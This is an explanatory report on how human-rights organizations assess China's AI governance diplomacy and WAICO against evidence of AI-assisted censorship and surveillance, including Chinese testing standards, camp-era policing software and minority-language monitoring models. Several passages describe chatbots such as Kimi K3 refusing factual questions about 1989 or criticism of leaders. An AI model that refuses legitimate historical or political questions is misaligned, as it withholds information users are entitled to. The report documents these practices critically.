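# How human-rights organizations judge China's AI governance diplomacy against its censorship and surveillance

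## What has China proposed, and which human-rights organizations have answered?

China's AI governance diplomacy is its government's effort, since October 2023, to shape how countries cooperate on artificial intelligence and what rules they adopt for it. It consists of a statement of principles, a United Nations resolution, two action plans and, since July 2026, an international organization headquartered in Shanghai. In official texts, China calls its approach "people-centered" and says that AI should serve human welfare, that poorer countries should share in it, and that every state should choose its own path.

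Human-rights organizations have spent years documenting how the Chinese government censors online speech and monitors its citizens. Some now argue that its AI diplomacy will spread these practices, while others write mainly about the censorship and surveillance. Evidence about policing in China is not by itself evidence about an international agreement, so linking the two requires a separate argument.

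### From principles to an organization

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI) at the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The GAIGI is a short, non-binding statement of principles. It asks states that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty of recipient countries. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media, notes that WAICO's founding agreement takes the phrase "people-centered approach" from the GAIGI.

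In 2024 China took the development half of this programme to the United Nations. On 1 July the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on capacity-building by consensus, with American support. Capacity-building is the UN's term for the training, equipment and institutions that let poorer countries use a technology. The resolution, like most Assembly resolutions, is a recommendation. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, interprets it as tying AI and development to national sovereignty. Basu also describes a "Group of Friends" of eighty countries and UN entities, co-chaired by China and Zambia, that promotes the same agenda through seminars and events. In September 2024 China added its own AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, a list of offers to developing countries.

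China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points cover areas including safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and it treats the UN as the main channel for global rules. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the same conference. Little was known at the time about how the organization would work.

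Twenty-nine governments signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, about a year after China proposed it. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman | Brunei, Iran, Viet Nam |
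| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal, Algeria | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The regional grouping comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standard-setting. By mid-August the total had reached 38, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported, and the Chinese foreign ministry still gave that figure in November. No major Western economy was among the founders. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, also notes that India, Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines were absent from the July ceremony and that only ten African states came.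 UN Secretary-General António Guterres did attend. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the GAIGI, though Hárs notes that he stopped short of endorsing it.

Signing the agreement to establish WAICO is separate from ratifying it, and most of the legal work seems to lie ahead. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, reproduced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first member to ratify it and described the organization as still in preparation, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). This is somewhat at odds with ChinaTechNews.com's statement in August that WAICO had already set up its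 secretariat.

According to SESEC's summary of the agreement, WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. Any state may join. WAICO's work is to build AI capacity, match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and support the UN's own processes. The summary lists no power to inspect companies or punish members.

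China made the best-known promises attached to WAICO. In his speech of 17 July, printed in full in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), Xi said that China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. The training offer is modest, at about a thousand places a year for more than a hundred countries, though what the trainees learn may matter more than how many there are.

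The main gaps in public information about WAICO concern its funding and voting rules. Shortly before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study written mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored fifteen AI governance bodies and texts on whether they had a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one point out of five. The signing has since produced a membership list and an outline of the structure. But in August, Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Bratislava, found that little was still known about how WAICO works or is funded. Her contribution to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes it as mostly a container for things China already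 does bilaterally. WAICO has no conduct to judge yet, so for now it can be judged only on its design and its sponsor.

### Who the organizations are

ARTICLE 19, a London organization named after the free-expression article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, engages most directly with China's AI governance diplomacy. Much of its work is assessing draft laws, treaties and technical standards against the right to free expression, and it lobbies in the bodies that write them. Its funding comes from governments, mainly European, and private foundations. Michael Caster, who heads its programme on China's influence abroad, wrote one of the expert assessments of WAICO that CEIAS collected.

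Researchers at Human Rights Watch, which is based in New York, interview victims and witnesses, collect documents and publish reports naming the officials or companies they hold responsible. They cannot do this freely inside China, so their reports on the country rely on interviews with people who have left, procurement notices and other official documents, and technical analysis of software. Private donors and foundations fund the organization, which refuses government money. Most of its writing on China and AI concerns abuses.

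Amnesty International is a mass-membership movement that also does research and uses its findings in petitions, letters and campaigns. Individual supporters provide most of its income, and it takes no government money for research or campaigning. Its AI work, too, is mainly about harms to people, and it extends beyond China. Its campaign against police facial recognition, for example, began in New York City.

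Freedom House, in Washington, publishes the annual *Freedom on the Net*, the source of the often-repeated statement that China has the world's worst conditions for internet freedom. *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023) is the edition that appeared in the same month as the GAIGI. For it, more than 85 analysts and advisers scored 70 countries out of 100, using 21 indicators of obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. China came last for the ninth year in a row. The score covers what internet users in each country can do and what happens to them. It does not cover a government's conduct at the UN, so China's rank cannot by itself settle anything about the GAIGI or WAICO. Freedom House also writes about authoritarian influence abroad, but in essays and policy recommendations, which are not backed by the scoring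 method. Its money has come mostly from the US government.

Two smaller groups, both in New York, appear less often. Human Rights in China, which Chinese students and scientists founded in 1989, translates and analyses Chinese documents and supports activists. Its funders have included the National Endowment for Democracy, a private foundation that depends on money from the US Congress. The Human Rights Foundation advocates for dissidents under authoritarian governments. It has private donors and a recent programme on AI as a tool for activists.

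### Two ideas of who holds the right

These organizations use different methods but the same standard, drawn from the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information" across borders, and Article 17 protects against arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Neither right is absolute. A government may restrict expression if a clear law allows it, if the aim is one the Covenant lists (other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals), and if the restriction is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Blocking news about a protest is much harder to justify under this test than blocking child-abuse images, which easily meets it. Funk and colleagues apply a version of the test when they count governments that blocked websites,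 including only blocks on content that free-expression standards ought to protect. They found 41 such governments among the 70.

China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind China as a party. The organizations answer that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights sets a standard for every state, though China's defenders can fairly reply that the Declaration has less legal force than a treaty. That defense does not cover WAICO as a whole, because Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have ratified the Covenant, and joining an AI organization does not release them from it.

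Cyber sovereignty, which Chinese texts now often call digital sovereignty, is the principle that each state decides how the internet and digital technology are governed on its territory. China restated it in a position paper for a UN meeting on information security in July 2026. In a passage quoted by ChinaTechNews.com, China wrote that countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" of technological development. Unlike the rights in the Covenant, which people hold against their own governments, this is a right that states hold against other states.

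Sovereignty and human-rights law can coexist in principle. Sovereignty settles who makes a decision, human-rights law limits what the decision may be, and a state exercises its sovereignty when it ratifies the Covenant. The dispute is over whether China's version of sovereignty leaves any room for those limits. Caster thinks it doesn't. In the CEIAS collection, he describes a model of digital governance "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". But a government's wish to control its own technology isn't evidence that it wants censorship. European governments also speak of digital sovereignty, mostly meaning control of their infrastructure and data, and a country that owns no large data centre has better reasons than they do to want that control.

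Even careful research can build the opposition into its measurements. Guey and colleagues summarize each body's outlook with one formula:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

On this index, WAICO scores +2.0, the Council of Europe's AI convention −1.5, and the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel 0. But the formula subtracts rights from sovereignty, so a body that stresses both heavily can get the same score as one that stresses neither. The index can therefore show which of the two WAICO emphasizes more, but not that sovereignty and rights exclude each other.

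A second disagreement concerns who should help make the rules. Under multilateral governance only states do, while multistakeholder governance also includes companies, engineers and civil-society groups, as at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. Caster argues that China works through the UN selectively, favouring the UN's state-centred processes over forums that give other groups a say. Basu describes an earlier history in which the United States promoted the multistakeholder internet, American firms profited from it, and China accepted it for lack of an alternative.

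ARTICLE 19 and its peers participate in multistakeholder forums, but in a body of governments they can expect to be excluded or admitted only as guests. This gives them an institutional reason to dislike WAICO, regardless of who funds them. It also gives them direct knowledge of what is lost when governments meet alone.

### Money, sanctions and bias

The Chinese government has often accused its critics of serving the US government. In December 2019, after the US Congress passed a law supporting the protesters in Hong Kong, China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on Human Rights Watch, Freedom House and three other American organizations, and accused them of encouraging violence there. In August 2020, days after the United States sanctioned eleven Hong Kong and Chinese officials, the ministry sanctioned eleven Americans, including Kenneth Roth, the head of Human Rights Watch, and Michael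 Abramowitz, the head of Freedom House. Both organizations rejected the accusation. The second round looks like simple retaliation because the numbers match, and the ministry did not base either round on a published correction of anything the two organizations had reported about surveillance or censorship.

Sanctions aside, there is still a serious objection, and it applies most strongly to Freedom House. The organization relies largely on US government grants and ranks China, the main US rival, last, which invites suspicion. The suspicion is stronger because, according to Basu, the State Department funded civil-society groups specifically to counter China's push on norms and standards in multilateral organizations. The United States also competes with China in AI governance diplomacy. By August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com, it had drafted but not sent a letter warning 35 partner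 countries against "duplicative initiatives", a phrase widely taken to mean WAICO, although the draft does not name it.

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and Freedom House had to cut staff and programmes. The freeze showed how deeply the organization depended on US government funding. Washington's willingness to withdraw that funding is weak evidence that Freedom House was never its instrument, because a funder that can withdraw support overnight has, if anything, more influence over a grantee.

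The organizations reply that funders do not control their findings, that they publish their methods, and that they criticize Western governments too. The 2023 *Freedom on the Net* partly supports this. Funk and colleagues fault governments in the United States and Europe for restricting, or considering restrictions on, websites and social media. They also praise the Biden administration as a "global leader" for its order on commercial spyware, at a time when that administration was a major source of Freedom House's income. The praise may well be deserved, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a less dependent author would have written the same.

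The charge of government funding is wrong about Human Rights Watch and Amnesty, but private money can also have conditions. In 2012 Human Rights Watch accepted $470,000 from a Saudi businessman on terms that barred its use for work on gay rights in the Middle East. It returned the money in 2020 and called the decision to take it deeply regrettable.

Funding can help explain why an organization studies China rather than another country, which abuses it puts first, and how warmly it writes about a donor. But readers can check a quotation from a published Chinese rule or police procurement notice against the original, whoever funded the research. An anonymous interview is harder to verify, and a country score is harder still because it combines dozens of judgments into one number. Forecasts, such as Caster's that WAICO will make China's approach to AI governance seem normal, are the hardest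 to verify. Readers can judge a forecast only by its argument, and the author's interests are a fair reason to read that argument more carefully.

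## What evidence do they give of AI-assisted censorship and surveillance in China?

Freedom House published the 2023 *Freedom on the Net* on 4 October, two weeks before Xi announced the GAIGI, so nothing in it can be a response to the initiative. *Freedom on the Net* ranked China last that year, with a score of 9 out of 100. China received 7 points out of 25 for access to the internet, 2 out of 35 for freedom from limits on content, and 0 out of 40 for respect for users' rights. Five of the nine points were for the speed and quality of Chinese networks.

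Freedom House's score for China is so low that it is almost useless for tracking AI-assisted censorship. China had already lost nearly every available point because of older censorship methods, so better automated filtering can hardly lower the total. Freedom House (2024) gave China and Myanmar 9 points each. China's score is still 9 in the abridged chapter of the 2025 edition, Freedom House's *China*, and on Freedom House's current *China* page, although chatbots became everyday software during those years.

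The text of the 2023 report is more informative. In February 2023, Funk and colleagues write, Chinese regulators ordered the technology groups Tencent and Ant to keep ChatGPT out of their services, and Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store. Foreign chatbots were a problem for the censors because developers had trained them on the global internet, including material that China suppresses. The government regulated the training data for Chinese products such as Baidu's ERNIE Bot, demanding "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Funk and colleagues add that the Communist Party defines those words. The behaviour of Chinese chatbots supports this interpretation, since they refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and repeated the Party's claims about Taiwan.

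The same report gives two different figures for how many countries push platforms to automate censorship. The key findings on the website list at least 21 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning against disfavoured political, social and religious speech. The body of the report lists at least 22 where social media companies had to moderate automatically, either because a rule required it or because the removal deadlines left them no other way. These could be counts of slightly different things, but Funk and colleagues also give 22 in the PDF version's key findings, with the same wording as on the website, so the 21 is probably a mistake. Their examples include India and Vietnam, so automated censorship is clearly not unique to China.

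*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest edition of Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net*, places China among the worst of the 38 countries it covers, alongside Myanmar and now Iran. Its overview has only one sentence on AI and Chinese censorship, which mentions the concern that AI models can reinforce censorship by governments like those of China and Russia. It gives no test or case in support. Most of the evidence about Chinese AI in *Freedom on the Net* still comes from the 2023 edition.

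### How a value becomes a refused question

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued a draft in April 2023 and the interim version in July. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. According to Freedom House, they require generated content to embody "core socialist values" and to avoid violent, obscene or fake information. They also classify the company behind a chatbot as a producer of online content, which makes it responsible under China's existing censorship rules for what the chatbot writes.

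"Core socialist values" is an official list of twelve, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. Engineers can't test software against such a list, so Chinese standard-setters have turned it into something measurable. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how they did this. It is a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government on defence and security. Because the Human Rights Foundation paid for the study and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch was one of its outside reviewers, it should not count as independent confirmation of what those two organizations believe. However, the standard it cites is a public document.

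That standard is GB/T 45654-2025, from a committee known as TC260 that works under the internet regulator and the market regulator. It sets requirements at two stages:

1. Before training, a company must screen its sources of data and drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable". It then checks at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96% must comply. With automated sampling, the threshold is 98%.
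2. After training, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 categories of risk. It draws 1,000 of them at random, and the model must answer at least nine out of ten acceptably.

GB/T marks a recommended standard, not a compulsory one. But Ryan and colleagues describe a separate system of government security assessments and algorithm registration that a model must complete before the public can use it, which gives companies a strong reason to follow the recommended test. The 31 categories also include discrimination, invasion of privacy and commercial wrongdoing, so much of the test resembles what a regulator elsewhere might ask for. Only the political categories have no counterpart in a democracy's safety rules. The regulations that Ryan and colleagues list forbid content that subverts state power or harms the national image, and a historian's account of 1989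 could plausibly fall under either ban.

Companies can also filter conversations as they happen. According to Freedom House, the founder of ChatYuan, an early Chinese chatbot, said the chatbot would filter certain keywords with more layers of review than people overseas might expect. Users see only the result, usually a refusal or a change of subject.

Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reported a small test of Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. When the testers asked Kimi to evaluate Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, or to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, it avoided the question and suggested another topic. When they asked it to evaluate Donald Trump, it replied directly and in detail. HRIC concludes that the contrast shows the Party's influence over Chinese models.

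The test proves very little by itself. HRIC does not give the exact wording, the language, the number of attempts, or whether the testers used Moonshot's own app, which could have a filter that the underlying model lacks. Trump is also a weak comparison, since a model might restrict its answers about many leaders but not about one as widely discussed as he is. A proper test would repeatedly put the same questions about many leaders to many models, including American ones. The Kimi result is believable mainly because it fits the published rules, which give Moonshot a strong reason to build a model that behaves this way.

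The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ran a more rigorous test in the same month. According to HRIC, the Board tested ten leading models, including some from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones. Some models would criticize leaders in the United States or Britain but not the government of China or another restrictive country.

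This result makes the Kimi test harder to interpret. HRIC presents the Board's finding as a sign that models can pick up restrictions from their information environment even without explicit government control. Funk and colleagues described one possible route in 2023, citing early research showing that censored training data affects a chatbot's answers. Developers may also be cautious about local laws. A refusal to criticize Xi therefore does not by itself show that a Chinese regulator caused it. However, the percentages combine all ten models, so they do not show how much of the gap came from the Chinese ones. They also concern requests for criticism, whereas Kimi refused a plain factual question about 1989 as well.

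Ryan and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They gave Chinese models 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found restrictions at several layers, from the model to the service built around it. Because they chose the images for their sensitivity, the results don't show how often an ordinary user encounters censorship. They published their method, including how they chose the models, the prompts they used and how they collected the data, so other researchers could repeat the test.

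### Machines and human censors

Most Chinese censorship still targets what people post, where AI's role is harder to observe. Researchers can see that a post has disappeared but usually cannot tell whether a language model, a keyword list or an employee removed it. Freedom House found in 2023 that almost 20% of a sample of 4,170 Weibo posts with dissent-related language had been deleted, but this figure does not show how many of the deletions involved AI.

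Ryan and colleagues studied company documents and job advertisements, and conclude that AI now does much of the censorship, scanning huge volumes of material and deleting banned items within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built censorship platforms and sell them to smaller Chinese firms. The law makes every platform responsible for what its users post, and small platforms cannot afford thousands of reviewers, so large companies can sell them the software they built for themselves. This makes censorship cheaper without any further order from the government. The sales are well documented, but how well the products work is less certain, because the descriptions come from the companies selling them.

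The same study also found limits to AI censorship. It reviewed more than 100 job postings for content censors and found that companies still need people for cultural and political judgment, though it predicts that future technology will reduce that need.

The Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, gives a reason to doubt how well AI censorship works. A censorship model learns from examples of forbidden speech, but the more a government represses, the fewer examples people produce, and those they do produce use puns and coded phrases that change quickly. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem". Training on posts from X or Facebook helps only partly, because Chinese speakers outside the censored internet write differently. When protesters held up blank sheets of paper in 2022, no model had learned to treat blank paper as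 dissent. Law hopes that this will keep happening, and the essay is partly meant to encourage activists. Language models have also become much better at understanding allusion, so filters may learn to catch coded speech that they now miss.

### The police app in Xinjiang

The best-known technical evidence on surveillance comes from Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The report examines a phone app that officials in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, used to send information to and receive it from a regional police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and reverse-engineered it with Cure53, a German security company, to find out what instructions officers received through it.

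The app prompted officers to record details as minor as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. It listed 36 types of people for special attention and 51 suspicious network tools, including virtual private networks and WhatsApp. Officers had instructions to investigate people for ordinary behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Avoiding the front door or seldom talking to the neighbours could also count against someone.

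This is strong evidence because it comes from instructions in the code rather than from witnesses. It is weaker as evidence about AI. Some of the rules that Human Rights Watch reconstructed were simple conditions, such as to investigate if the person driving a car is not its registered owner. The researchers had the app but not the central system, so they partly had to infer how that system combined its data and whether it used machine learning to do so. Human Rights Watch also had to correct its account of the app's code from Face++, a facial-recognition product, after concluding that the code had never worked there.

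This evidence describes software from about 2018. It shows that a Chinese regional government built a system that treated everyday behavior as grounds for suspicion, but it does not show what police in Xinjiang use today.

### What the organizations found in 2025

The recent annual reports contain little about AI. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* (2026) describes one of the world's most stringent systems of surveillance and censorship, and reports that several hundred thousand Uyghurs are still unjustly imprisoned. Its examples are mostly prosecutions. A court reportedly sentenced Peng Lifa to nine years for hanging pro-democracy banners on a Beijing bridge in 2022. After an activist abroad projected slogans onto a building in Chongqing by remote control, police harassed the activist's family and friends in China. The chapter mentions AI only in passing, in a story about pornographic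 images on Telegram. In a press release for the same report, Human Rights Watch (2026) quotes Maya Wang, its deputy Asia director and the reviewer of ASPI's study, on an "increasingly disastrous human rights record", without reference to AI.

Amnesty International's entry, *The State of the World's Human Rights; China 2025*, has more about online control than about AI. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a two-month campaign against posts that "incited hostility" or "spread pessimism". The broadcasting regulator had already introduced licences for short online dramas, which now need approval before release. In the one AI case, distributors halted the release of the film *Together* after viewers discovered that somebody had used AI to turn a same-sex wedding into a heterosexual one. Amnesty does not identify who ordered the change, which may have come from an official or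 from a company guessing what officials wanted.

These entries would support a harsh judgment of censorship and policing in China even if they never mentioned AI, but they do not establish that AI made either worse in 2025. The main source for that is again Ryan and colleagues, who found AI entering every stage of criminal justice, from policing to courts and prisons. The government is pressing courts to use AI for routine paperwork and even for recommending judgments and sentences. iFlyTek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition, is a major supplier.

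The organizations' most serious finding is that the Chinese state is funding language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people write and say in them. The state is doing this because commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly, and few customers would pay for better ones. Some of the state-funded models are already being tested. If they work, they would remove a practical obstacle to surveillance that has given speakers of these languages a little privacy.

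The strength of these findings depends on the type of document they rely on. A procurement notice can show that an agency wanted a system and why, which is often the hardest thing to prove about a government. It cannot show whether the system worked or how many people it affected. Ryan and colleagues' warning that AI in court could deepen discrimination and make appeals harder is a prediction rather than a report of actual cases. They also argue that AI harms are deliberate in China but mostly result from neglect in democracies. This is convincing for political censorship, since the aim is written into the rules. It is harder to establish for sentencing software, which can be unfair anywhere for reasons they list when discussing democracies, such as biased systems and weak oversight.

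### China's answer

The Chinese government denies the abuses in Xinjiang. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that they may amount to crimes against humanity, while Human Rights Watch says that they do. The office repeated its concerns three times in 2025. According to Amnesty, China rejected its calls to end arbitrary detention and account for the people held. Chinese officials have described their policy as lawful counter-terrorism after a series of deadly attacks. They called the camps vocational training centres and said that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. They also said that surveillance protects the public and targets no ethnic group.

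The attacks did happen, and public order is a legitimate aim under the human-rights Covenant. But in its answer, the government does not address the details of the police app. It does not need to know who avoids the front door to stop bombings, and treating those people as suspects is neither necessary nor proportionate. The government could also let independent observers work freely in Xinjiang, but it does not, so its denials are as hard to verify as the organizations' interviews.

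China mostly defends its content rules. Its officials say that the internet is subject to law like everything else and that every country removes harmful material. Amnesty reports that the Cyberspace Administration ordered the app RedNote to deal with posts about LGBTI topics and about women who choose to stay single, saying that the posts "distorted values" and undermined "online civility". Part of this defence is sound. Funk and colleagues accept that automated moderation helps to catch child-abuse images and influence operations. India and several Western governments also have rules for AI-generated media that overlap with China's.

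The defence fails for political speech. The Covenant does not allow a government to restrict criticism of a president or descriptions of a massacre to spare itself embarrassment. Phrases such as "spreading pessimism" are also too vague for people to know in advance what is forbidden. Freedom House found that users have no formal way to appeal against censorship and cannot challenge a directive in court, so no judge decides whether a deletion was necessary.

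## How do the organizations read the diplomacy itself?

China's official texts on AI contain much that a human-rights organization could endorse. The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "democracy, and freedom" among humanity's common values and opposes bias based on ethnicity or belief. But the term "human rights" does not appear in it, in the ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), or in its summary of the WAICO agreement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

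The table below compares the wording. Its WAICO column combines the ministry's summary with Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which lists WAICO's guiding principles.

| Subject | GAIGI (October 2023) | Action Plan (July 2025) | WAICO agreement, as summarized (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI must respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws | A general principle, and a basis for digital governance among states | A guiding principle, beside "the diversity of civilizations" |
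| Privacy | Protect it, and oppose illegal collection of personal data | Protect it, including when public bodies use AI | Not mentioned |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Safety and controllability" | Not mentioned |
| Disinformation | Opposes using AI to spread it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| "People-centered" AI | Yes | "In service of humanity" instead | Yes |
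| Human rights, free expression, access to information | None named | None named | None named |

A summary can leave things out, so the last column doesn't prove that the agreement itself omits privacy or rights. These texts also refer to human rights indirectly. WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, which include respect for human rights. In the Action Plan, China promises to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement in which governments committed themselves to protecting human rights online. A WAICO member that wanted to discuss censorship could therefore cite these commitments, but it would have to raise the issue itself.

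The sovereignty clause of the GAIGI is stronger in Chinese than in English. The Chinese version also requires suppliers to accept the legal jurisdiction of the country they sell to. This protects small countries, because it makes foreign AI companies, whether Chinese or American, answerable to local courts. But where local law requires censorship, the clause also requires the company to censor. China doesn't make this conditional on the local law respecting people's rights.

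"People-centered" has a less clear meaning. In the GAIGI, the approach has two premises, the security of society and respect for "the rights and interests of humanity". The Chinese phrase for the second is 人类权益, not 人权, the usual term for human rights. In a report by CGTN (2024), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, the Shanghai scholar Lu Chuanying traces the approach to the old idea of *minben*, "people as the foundation", meaning that a country should serve its people. Lu adds that AI must respect individual rights as well as promote collective well-being. But a duty to serve the people does not by itself give them a way to complain when the government fails to serve them, and free expression is one of the main ways to do so.

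China does use the term "human rights" in some settings. The Hangzhou government's *China promotes "tech for good" to safeguard human rights* (2026) describes a forum on human rights and the right to development, held in Beijing in June 2026 with over 400 participants. Global Times, a Party newspaper, reported that scholars and officials at an earlier forum, in April 2025, discussed AI as a means of securing rural people's right to health. These are serious rights, and a government fulfils most of them by providing something, whereas free expression mostly requires it not to interfere.

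### Who has responded

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 called the GAIGI "firmly rooted in principles of cyber sovereignty" in an April 2025 email interview with Filip Noubel of the news site Global Voices, published as *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia*. The interview was mostly about cybersecurity rules in Asia, and Caster did not go through the GAIGI clause by clause. His argument was about the Cyberspace Administration, which writes China's rules for generative AI but also runs censorship and has a role in the Party's propaganda department. If China offers other countries its "best practice" in AI, Caster expects some of them to adopt this regulator's idea of network security, which includes controlling what people say on the network.

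Caster's August 2026 assessment of WAICO, in the CEIAS collection, explains how the body could matter without enforcement powers. It can bring governments together, train officials and set technical standards, and over time such work shapes what people accept as international best practice. WAICO would not need to replace any existing forum, because its members could get used to China's approach in WAICO and then argue for it in more influential forums. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonizing technical standards among WAICO's main declared functions. Whether the members will carry China's positions elsewhere is still a guess.

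Human Rights in China (HRIC) responded in the month of the signing with its *Digital Rights Report* (2026), which asks whether China's growing role could normalize a model in which "political censorship and ideological conformity are treated as components of AI safety". As evidence, HRIC cites its own small test of the Kimi K3 chatbot and a July 2026 study by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that China's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from the Party's account of events as a security risk. The report does not quote the WAICO agreement or show that China has brought this meaning of "safety" into it.

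HRIC's worry about the word "safety" is still worth taking seriously, because other readers find it encouraging. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, quotes China's call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework" in its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The phrase comes from point 10 of the Action Plan, where China lists risk assessment, data security, interpretability and emergency response, none of which concerns political content. HRIC's fear would come true only if later documents defined "safety" the way China's domestic standards do.

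In a short statement published on 2 July 2026, two weeks before the signing, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026) urges American policymakers to be cautious about any cooperation with China on AI. It warns them not to mistake a lack of visible opposition inside China for public consensus, because journalists, labour advocates and human-rights lawyers who might object cannot do so safely. The statement concerns who gets to speak in Chinese AI policy and does not mention the GAIGI or WAICO.

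Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Freedom House do not appear to have published any statement on the GAIGI or WAICO. Their reports on repression do not show what they think of either, because an organization can condemn censorship in China and still welcome AI training for Zambian engineers, or consider a body with no known budget too minor to comment on.

The most detailed critique is by an individual, Yaqiu Wang, who formerly worked at Human Rights Watch and Freedom House. It appeared in March 2026 in *China Brief*, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) compares the GAIGI and the Action Plan with China's joint statements with other governments. Wang finds that all of them emphasize sovereignty and development and omit free expression and access to information.

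### Hypocrisy or open promotion of state control

Critics accuse China of two different things, often in the same article. The first is that China is hypocritical and speaks of fairness and freedom abroad to cover what it does at home. The second is that China openly promotes state control and means what it says about sovereignty. Both can be true of the programme as a whole, but not of the same clause. For example, a government that declares every state free to run its own internet is consistent when it censors its own.

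The accusations also need different evidence. A critic alleging hypocrisy has to show that China made a clear commitment and then broke it. Showing that China promotes state control takes wording that puts the state ahead of the individual, and some sign that other governments will act on it.

Wang makes both accusations. The article's best example of hypocrisy is a joint statement with France from May 2024, in which China agreed that AI should respect "linguistic plurality and cultural diversity". The Uyghur and Tibetan surveillance models that Ryan and colleagues described contradict that. The contradiction is even clearer with the GAIGI's clause against ethnic bias, which China wrote without a partner and which explicitly covers data collection and algorithm design.

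Disinformation is another promising case, though Wang doesn't use it. In the GAIGI, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion and interfere in other countries. OpenAI has reported that Chinese influence operators used ChatGPT to analyse public opinion and tailor content to their targets, according to Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026), by its East Asia editor, Oiwan Lam. If those operators worked for the Chinese state, China broke its own principle. Propaganda aimed at Chinese citizens is a weaker example because the clause seems mainly concerned with powerful foreigners. The Chinese text is about exploiting an "advantage" in AI technology, and it ends with other countries' sovereignty.

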